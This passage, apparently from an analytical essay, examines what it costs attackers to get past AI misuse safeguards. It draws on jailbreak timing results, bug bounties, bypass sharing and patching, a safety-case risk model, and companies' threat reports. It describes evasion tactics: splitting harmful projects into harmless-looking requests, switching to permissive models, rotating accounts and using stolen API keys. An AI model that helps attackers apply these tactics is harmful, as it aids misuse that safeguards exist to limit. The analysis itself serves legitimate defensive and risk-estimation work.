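A second stage that handles only one query in 18 can use 18 times as much computing per query as one that handles every query, for the same total. If the defender uses that computing to run a classifier that better separates harmful from harmless messages, the threshold can be even stricter without causing more refusals.

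Anthropic's second stage combines both scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the system blocks any exchange with a final score above 0. If an attacker lowers the classifier's score to −2 but the probe's score is still 3, the final score is 0.75 and the attack fails. Combining the scores doesn't help against an attacker who fools the probe, because the exchange then never reaches the second stage.

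### Expert hours

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI systems, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its specialists have found universal jailbreaks in every system they have tested. The jailbroken systems' answers were nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. For requests about biological misuse, the specialists took 10 minutes to jailbreak one leading system, which had a weakness that was already public. Another system, released six months later, took them over 7 hours and required a new bypass.

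This improvement is uneven. Davies (2025) reports in *State of Jailbreaks* that AISI took about 5 hours to bypass safeguards against biological misuse, but 10 minutes for other harmful requests. Open-weight models were about 15 times easier to defeat than closed ones, though publicly available bypasses also worked quickly on some recent closed systems. A model's general ability explained less than 10% of the variation in its resistance to attack, so AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work each company puts into its defences.

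In May 2026, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* reported that AISI's team took about six hours to get hacking advice from the newest version of ChatGPT. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, probably describing the same test, adds that one bypass worked for every malicious cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. Automated search has reduced the human effort required, so an expert may be able to find more attacks in an hour in 2026 than in 2024.

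OpenAI's next models may take longer to jailbreak. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But these tests measure refusals on a chosen set of attacks, and a model can do well on them without new attacks taking much longer to find.

An outsider would also need more hours than AISI did. In one collaboration, OpenAI gave AISI prototypes of its safeguards, versions of its models with some restrictions removed, and the reasoning of its internal monitors. Testers could also attack one part of the system at a time, with other parts switched off. An outsider has to attack the whole system at once, with much less information about why an attempt failed.

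### What hours and bounties measure

One tester found the only high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's final system after 30 hours of work, which would cost $1,500 at $50 an hour. All testers together spent 1,736 hours, which would cost $86,800 at the same rate.

The 30 hours is the time taken by someone who succeeded, and it excludes everyone who tried for as long or longer without success. The larger figure is more relevant to an attacker who is no better than the average tester and can't tell in advance whether they will be lucky. For a defender who wants to know how soon anyone will find a bypass, the 30 hours is more useful, because a quick success is likely when enough people try.

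Discovery times also depend heavily on chance. In the system with separate classifiers, testers found four bypasses that got answers to all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours. They found one such bypass for the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. The longer time may mean that the exchange classifier is much harder to bypass, or just that one tester was slow.

If someone claims a bounty for bypassing a classifier, a bypass was available for that amount or less. Companies have been raising their offers. Anthropic's top reward rose from $15,000 to between $25,000 and $35,000 in its later programmes. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 in April for the first bypass that got the model to answer five biology questions. Three months later, OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled this to $50,000 and made the programme permanent. It is open only to accepted applicants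 who sign a confidentiality agreement.

When only the first finder gets paid, a bounty can go unclaimed even if finding a bypass would cost less than the reward. If ten equally skilled people compete for $25,000, each can expect $2,500 at most, which covers 50 hours at $50 an hour. A bypass that takes 200 hours to find would cost $10,000, well below the reward, but sensible testers might still not attempt it. In practice, many testers work for less than $50 an hour. Anthropic's first bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour and the public challenge about $15, so curiosity and reputation must have made up some of the difference.

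A raised reward is also ambiguous, because the company may believe its system has become harder to defeat or may just want more people to test it.

### Sharing a bypass and patching it

A universal jailbreak is expensive to find and almost free to use again. Suppose it takes 40 hours at $50 an hour, or $2,000. An attacker with eight questions pays $250 for each answer. If 1,000 people share the result, each pays $2 for all eight, or 25 cents per answer. In general,

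cost per answer = (hours × hourly wage) / (people sharing × questions each asks)

Red-teaming measures the cost of finding an attack. The cost per person also depends on how many people use the attack after it is found, and that number can change the result far more. If 1,000 people use it, a defence that makes the search ten times as long raises the cost from $2 to $20 each.

OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered a larger reward for a reusable bypass. A single bypass that got all ten questions answered could earn $25,000, while a team that needed several bypasses could earn $10,000.

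The defender's best response is to shorten the life of each bypass. In their work on estimating risk, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues imagine a developer who adds every reported or detected bypass to the training data and updates the classifiers every 24 hours. They assume that a novice can use at most three answers a day, since each one leads to other work. A $2,000 bypass that lasts a day then yields three answers at $667 each. Eight answers take three days and three bypasses, which cost $6,000, or $750 per answer.

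An attacker who can get around a patch with a small change needs much less time than the first bypass took, so a patch also has to cover similar bypasses. OpenAI tests GPT-6 Astra against bypasses from earlier rounds of testing to catch any that work again, and runs new automated attacks to look for others.

Patching also depends on the developer noticing the bypass. If each use has a 1% chance of revealing it, the bypass lasts 100 uses on average, and a $2,000 search works out to $20 per use. At a 0.1% chance, it lasts 1,000 uses and costs $2 per use. Sharing a bypass widely lowers the cost for everyone but gets it noticed sooner, so the most dangerous owner may be someone who keeps it secret and uses it sparingly. Developers cannot patch copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

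Bounties compete with this kind of sharing. Someone who finds a bypass can sell it to OpenAI once for $50,000, or to 1,000 people for $50 each. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers also buy bypasses on black markets whenever the price falls to what a novice might pay. Once the developer patches a bypass, it stops working for other buyers, but a developer known to buy bypasses reliably may also encourage people to produce more.

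### From measured effort to an estimate of risk

None of these figures shows by itself whether a chatbot is safe enough to release. A classifier that takes a week of work to evade might deter almost everyone who wants to write malware but almost nobody who already plans to spend a year on a weapon. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, show how a developer could use such figures in a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence for each step, that a system's risk is below a stated limit.

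Their model covers novices, meaning people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000. It begins with the time that such people are willing to invest. The expected yearly damage is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful one, f(t) describes how many people invest time t, and p(t) is their chance of success. The developer estimates this for a world without the chatbot and for one with it. The difference is the chatbot's uplift, the risk it adds.

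Safeguards enter the model as a delay. Red-teamers work through a set of harmful requests, and the developer records E(r), the total time it takes to get r of them answered. If a novice with an unprotected chatbot would make Q requests a day, then

p_safeguarded(r/Q + E(r)) = p_unprotected(r/Q)

Novices reach the same chance of success, but the time they spend evading the classifier delays them, and some will give up before they get there.

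Suppose ten novices a year make an attempt. Six give up before day 100, three last 150 days and one lasts 300. With an unprotected chatbot, anyone who lasts 120 days has a 10% chance of success, so the four who last that long produce 0.4 expected successes a year. Without any chatbot, only the most persistent novice has a chance of succeeding, at 2%, which gives 0.02 expected successes a year. The unprotected chatbot's uplift is therefore 0.38 expected successes a year.

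If safeguards take two hours to evade for every request, a novice who makes two requests a day for 120 days spends another 480 hours, or 60 working days, on evasion. The work then takes 180 days, and only one of the ten novices lasts that long. Expected successes fall to 0.1 and the uplift falls to 0.08, about a fifth of its previous value.

A universal jailbreak that takes 40 hours to find and then works every time adds only five days. Four people last that long, and the uplift returns to 0.38. The 40 hours have no effect on risk in this example, even though 40 is far more than two, because the novice spends that time only once. If daily patches force the novice to spend four hours adapting the bypass each day, evasion again takes 480 hours and the uplift falls back to 0.08.

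Clymer and colleagues recommend continuing these tests after release because many more people can then search for bypasses and share them. They also simulate a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes the safeguards useless. In their example, the risk takes three months to exceed the limit because novices need time to use what they learn, so a developer who can repair the system or restrict access within one month would act in time. This reasoning fails for harms that take only a few days, and Clymer and colleagues do not resolve those cases.

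The model's developers describe it as a toy with highly uncertain inputs, and they know that several of its assumptions are false. For instance, it keeps the number of attempts the same however easy the chatbot makes them, although an easy method might attract people who would never have tried. The figures for damage per success and the patience of would-be attackers come from expert judgement. In the example, raising the three people's limit from 150 days to 190 raises the safeguarded uplift from 0.08 to 0.38, and red-teaming could not show which limit is right. The model is still useful for comparing safeguards, because it distinguishes changes that make every request harder from those that affect only the first.

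### Do paid testers resemble attackers?

The safety case requires E(r) to be no higher for testers than for real attackers, so that any error makes the chatbot look more dangerous than it is. Clymer and colleagues therefore want testers who are more skilled than novices and at least as well equipped, and who are well paid for success. Developers should hire people with a record of defeating safeguards, drop those who perform poorly, and exclude anyone who owns shares in the company.

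Skill is the easiest of these conditions to meet. AISI expects a novice to need far longer than its experts' seven hours, and the testers in these programmes had feedback that no attacker gets. But the condition compares testers with the average novice working alone. If a bypass can spread, a novice doesn't have to find it, so the relevant skill is that of the best person willing to share or sell one. Clymer and colleagues respond by letting testers search the internet and buy bypasses with the same budget as a novice. This accounts for bypasses that are on sale, but not for those shared privately among people who trust each other.

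A safety case about novice attackers also doesn't cover trained scientists or governments, and a paid tester may be a poor substitute for an expert attacker. An expert knows which answers are useful and can spot wrong ones, so a bypass that gives only partial answers may be enough for them.

Testers' motives can bias red-teaming results in either direction. Testers stop when the reward stops rising. Anthropic's first programme paid in full for answers with half the normal detail, and Sharma and colleagues concede that stronger incentives might have produced stronger attacks. Later programmes paid extra for answers with at least 75% of the detail. Some testers get bored and quit after a few evenings, whereas someone with a grievance may keep going for months without pay. But most people who are curious about a dangerous topic would never put in the 30 hours that a professional spends for a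 chance at $35,000.

Of the differences between testers and real attackers, fear of being caught is the hardest to convert into hours of effort. Repeatedly banning testers would slow the test and make its results erratic, so Clymer and colleagues suggest leaving testers' accounts open and adding the time a real user would need to get a new one, which a separate team measures. This accounts for the inconvenience of a ban but not for fear of the police. Someone who takes that threat seriously may never send a first message, and the developer can account for such people in the model only by guessing a lower number of attempts.

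## Observed behaviour of real attackers

Cost models assume that attackers give up when an attack costs them more than they gain from it. This should be easiest to check for spammers, who mostly want money, but their financial records are rarely public. In *Spamalytics*, Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) measured the income directly. They infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, and changed the links in some of its messages to point to harmless copies of the advertised websites.

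### What a spammer can afford

Over 26 days, Storm sent almost 350 million of the altered messages for an online pharmacy. Of the recipients, 28 tried to buy something, about one per 12.5 million messages, and their orders would have totalled $2,731.88. Pharmacies of this kind paid spammers up to about half of each sale, so the spammer would have earned at most about $3.90 per million messages. Hiring someone to send spam reportedly cost just under $80 per million, about 20 times as much. Storm kept sending anyway, and Kanich and colleagues suspect that its operators ran the pharmacy campaign themselves and so never paid the retail price.

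A spammer who brings in $3.90 per million messages can't afford to spend even a hundredth of a cent getting each one past a filter, because a million messages would then cost $100.

An attacker can afford to spend much more on a disguise that a program can apply to every message. Kanich and colleagues estimate that they handled about 1.5% of Storm's activity and that the whole pharmacy campaign took in around $7,000 a day. If half of that went to the spammer, a disguise that kept the campaign running was worth up to $3,500 for each day it lasted, enough to pay for 70 hours of work at $50 an hour. Storm's software generated a different version of the message for each recipient, a technique spammers had developed in response to filters that read the text.

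A spammer's main cost is writing the program that adds words to messages. After that, another word costs almost nothing, so Dalvi and colleagues' spam game is wrong to make every added word cost a twentieth of what one message earns. Similarly, a universal jailbreak takes work to develop but almost none to reuse.

Kanich and colleagues warn strongly against applying their rates to other campaigns. They recorded only 28 purchases, so chance alone could have moved the total by a third in either direction. But even ten times as many sales would have brought in only $39 per million messages, so it is fairly safe to conclude that spammers can spend very little on each message.

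### Attackers who don't optimise

Much of the theory assumes that attackers find the easiest evasion. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese and colleagues compared this assumption with what people in industry see. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese's team could not identify one real attacker who used gradients, the slopes that show which change to an input lowers a classifier's score fastest.

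*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about software that watches networks for break-ins, and gives reasons to expect it. Outsiders can't see such a system's weights, it isn't designed to answer their queries, and changing one of its features often means changing others. According to the paper, the most practical attacks are simple changes made with no knowledge of the classifier and no test queries.

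The lack of evidence that attackers search for the lowest-cost change isn't conclusive, because people who find a disguised input usually can't tell how the attacker arrived at it. But it is consistent with attackers' incentives, since an attacker with budget to spare can stop at the first crude change that works. Minimal adversarial cost is therefore a poor predictor of what most attackers will do.

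Automation may be changing this. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, modified and rebuilt it until it went undetected. This is close to the search in Lowd and Meek's theory, where the attacker learns only whether each attempt passes. The group didn't need gradients, and each extra attempt took almost no human labour. But an attacker can often run security software privately, while every query to a chatbot's classifier goes to the company that runs it.

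### Who gets caught, and what they wanted

The chatbot companies' threat reports describe misuse by a wide range of people and groups. One Anthropic report, covering December 2025 to August 2026, includes suspected state-backed spies, criminals, sellers of spyware, propaganda institutions and a lone political activist. Anthropic's earlier *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (August 2025) includes a large extortion operation and a criminal with only basic coding skills who sold ransomware. The cases in OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) run from romance scams to covert influence campaigns.

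Most of the attackers observed wanted chatbots to do work for them, such as coding, translating and writing large amounts of text. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that in late 2025 attackers used AI to research targets, deceive people and write malware faster. Google (2026) also reported in February that it had seen no direct attacks on frontier models by the skilled, persistent groups that security researchers usually associate with governments, but that it had seen private companies frequently try to copy its models by querying them.

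Attackers who want a chatbot to do work for them often have nothing to disguise. In one of Anthropic's cases, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to buy goods for Russian defence customers through third countries. The individual requests, for price quotes, tender documents and supplier searches, looked ordinary. The minimal adversarial cost of such messages is zero, because the message the attacker would most like to send already passes the classifier. The provider can find the harm only by looking at the whole account.

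### What they do after a refusal

When Claude or its classifiers refused a request, the people in Anthropic's report usually kept going. Their next step varied:

| Operation | What was refused | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Russian propaganda desk in the Central African Republic | naming real people as militants | switched to anonymous sources |
| Election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia | requests that included political defamation | negotiated milder wording |
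| Account linked to Chinese local security services | a weekly report for suppressing unrest | asked again and got guidance naming ten citizens to control |
| Iranian malware developer | nine in ten openly malicious requests | divided the work into tasks that looked harmless |
| Platform serving virologists in countries where Claude isn't available | a grant application for making a virus spread more easily | sent refused requests to another company's model |

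The attackers gave up very different amounts by taking these steps. The propaganda desk had wanted to provoke security forces into acting against named people, and a story with anonymous sources is a much weaker substitute. In the theory's terms, the desk moved far from its ideal message. The Malaysian platform gave up some wording and continued to build the same product.

Splitting a project into harmless-looking parts is easy for an expert and hard for a novice, because it requires knowing what the parts are and how they fit together. A group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets divided its work so that no single session revealed the purpose. Anthropic blocked many of its requests but not all. The group was already running three weapons programmes, and it test-fired a rocket, apparently without success. A cost model that counts changes to one message cannot represent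 this kind of evasion, since each message may be exactly what the attacker wants to send.

### Cases the reports can't contain

All of this evidence has a selection problem. A threat report can include only people whom the company detected, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and new, and that they are not typical. A larger, separate Anthropic study has similar limits. It covered 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, but only accounts that Anthropic's own automated safeguards and investigations had found and that had enough detail for a thorough analysis.

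Suppose 1,000 people send a chatbot a harmful request and get refused. Of these, 900 give up and nobody investigates them. Another 80 persist openly, and the company catches half. The remaining 20 persist but conceal what they are doing, and the company catches a tenth. The company's report then describes 42 people, all of whom persisted and only two of whom concealed their aims. Although 90% of the original group gave up and a fifth of those who persisted concealed their aims, a reader of the report might conclude that refusals deter nobody and that concealment is rare.

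The reports therefore exaggerate how persistent attackers are and understate how often they evade detection. They are good evidence that a behaviour occurs, but not of how common it is. Two of Anthropic's cases suggest what its own systems can miss. Anthropic found the operation in the Central African Republic after a tip from outside investigators, and one in Kenya after OpenAI had noticed a repeat offender on OpenAI's service.

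A company cannot tell an attacker who switches to another chatbot from one who gives up. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the attackers the company catches increasingly seem to use several models. One influence operation, probably Russian, used ChatGPT to write prompts that appeared to be meant for other companies' video generators. No single provider sees all of such a project, so none can add up what the attacker spent on it.

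### What a ban costs

Companies respond to most detected misuse by closing the account. Whether this deters anyone depends on how likely a ban is and how much a new account costs:

expected loss from bans = b × A × N

Here b is the chance that a query leads to a ban, A is the cost of a replacement account, including the value of the time spent getting one, and N is the number of queries. The loss is proportional to N, so bans do much more harm to an attacker who has to search for a bypass than to one who already has one that works.

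The table compares two searches when each query has a 1% chance of leading to a ban. In the first, a person spends two minutes on each query and values their time at $50 an hour. In the second, a program sends queries at one cent each. The account prices are illustrative.

| Search | Cost of the queries | Bans, with $20 accounts | Bans, with $1,000 accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, 200 queries | $333 | $40 | $2,000 |
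| Program, 14,000 queries | $140 | $2,800 | $140,000 |

Bans become the larger expense once b × A exceeds the other costs of a query. That happens when an account costs more than $167 for the person, or more than $1 for the program. Identity checks are one of the few ways to raise A that far, because an attacker then needs a new identity as well as a new email address. They should work best against automated searches, because the other costs of those searches are very low.

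A ban ends the attack for anyone who can't get a second identity. If each query has a 1% chance of triggering a ban, that attacker has only a 13% chance of completing 200 queries.

The cases in the reports suggest that A is often low. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce at least 1,500 fake headlines in batches of 15. That is fewer than four batches per account, so he can't have paid much for each account. The Iranian malware developer used free accounts registered to 16 one-person organisations. After Anthropic banned the platform that served virologists, its operator was back within days, and within weeks was using subscriptions registered to new identities.

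The chance of a ban per query can also be very small. Anthropic describes a reseller that gave more than a dozen customers access to Claude through one account and exchanged tens of thousands of messages in a few days. Even if an account costs $1,000, that adds only five cents per message if it lasts for 20,000 messages. Most of the reseller's messages may have been harmless, but harmless messages help protect the few harmful ones.

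#### Stolen accounts

Criminal groups steal API keys, the codes that let a company's software use a chatbot and charge the usage to the company. If the provider blocks a stolen key, the owner loses access and the thief switches to another key. The thief also loses the key's resale value, but that may be far less than the cost of passing an identity check. Anthropic found that one political activist ran a month-long hacking campaign entirely on stolen keys, switching between them so that his traffic blended in with that of their owners. A key stolen by another group lasted about three weeks.

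In 2008, email providers used a shared blacklist that in effect banned spamming computers very quickly. Kanich and colleagues found that 81% of the machines they observed in the Storm botnet appeared on it. Machines that weren't already listed when they received their instructions were typically added about an hour and a half later. The blacklist reduced delivery to many providers, but Storm could infect an estimated 3,500 to 8,500 new computers a day, so its operators could replace blocked machines with other people's computers.

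Thieves can get around identity checks too. One criminal group in Anthropic's report automated getting through the identity checks of online exchanges and marketplaces. It also tricked people into completing a real check and then took over the verified session. These methods take work, so a check still raises the price of an account, though not necessarily to the price of a genuine new identity.

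### When another model will do

The margin rule subtracts the net value of the attacker's best alternative from the value of success, so no attacker will pay more to get past a classifier than an equally useful alternative costs. Suppose help from a protected chatbot is worth $10,000 to an attacker. If another model gives help worth $9,000 and costs $500 to use, switching is worth $8,500, so the attacker will spend at most $1,500 to evade the classifier. If the other model's help is worth only $1,000, the limit rises to $9,500.

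The platform for virologists had made switching between models almost effortless. Its operator wrote software that sent biology questions directly to more permissive models, and a test to check that questions Claude would normally refuse never reached it. Customers didn't have to notice a refusal or decide what to do about it.

Attackers blocked from using one model can also switch to another from the same company. A researcher who was planning experiments to adapt bird flu to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, but only with Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, which are among Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic says that the classifiers on its stronger models forced the researcher to use these weaker ones, and judges that the weaker models gave mostly clerical help. If that is right, the classifiers worked even though the researcher kept using Claude, because the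 remaining help was much less useful.

Attackers can instead use open models, which anyone can download and run. No provider can block access to these models or ban their users, and nobody reviews the users' conversations. A consultant used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the system runs on local models, so banning his account stopped his development work without shutting the system down. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months.

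A model four months behind the best closed model, or even a much older one, is good enough for producing propaganda, scam messages and simple malware. A classifier on the best closed model therefore mostly causes these attackers to switch to other models. It may still be worth having, since some people won't bother to switch, but the provider can't count every blocked request as a harm prevented.

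The four-month lag between closed and open models matters more for work at the limit of what models can do, such as finding unknown flaws in widely used software. A defender who gets the better model first can use the time to repair the flaws. For biological weapons, the lag in general ability may not match the lag in the relevant biology, and an attacker who plans to spend two years on a project can wait four months. Classifiers on closed models can therefore delay such an attacker, but the length of the delay depends on what the developers of open models release.

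Some attackers clearly don't consider the alternatives good enough and will work hard to reach the best models. One Russian-speaking criminal group attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. It also tried more than a dozen ways to reach a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but all of them failed. The virologists used American models through a covert reseller even though others were available.

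### Aims without a market price

Profit-seekers fit the cost models best, because others can estimate an upper limit on their gain. A spammer who earns $3.90 per million messages stops if the cost rises to $5, unless he finds a way to lower it. The source of the gain isn't always obvious, though. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles on some 70 fake news sites, most of which drew little response from readers. The operation is consistent with a business that sells influence to clients. If so, the agency's gain was its fee, which it could earn even if the propaganda persuaded nobody.

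The activist with the stolen keys had no comparable limit. He was a French speaker who acted alone. He attacked political parties, media and think tanks, got into at least 14 of 42 targets, and built a search engine for looking up members of a political movement by name. Nothing in the report suggests that he was trying to sell the data. Raising his costs by $1,000 might have stopped him if he didn't have the money, but he would still have thought the attack was worth it.

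Attackers employed by a state draw a salary whether or not a request succeeds, and their superiors decide how long they keep trying. An extra ten hours of work may be no personal loss to them, but their office may switch tools if the one they use becomes unreliable.

For attackers like these, a defender can't estimate the attacker's budget from what success would sell for. Observed effort gives a lower limit but no upper limit. Someone who has spent 100 hours trying to evade a classifier must have thought success was worth at least that much effort, or misjudged how long it would take. Time, skill and access to accounts are easier to estimate than motive, so a defender does better to estimate what these attackers are able to do than how much they would be willing to do.
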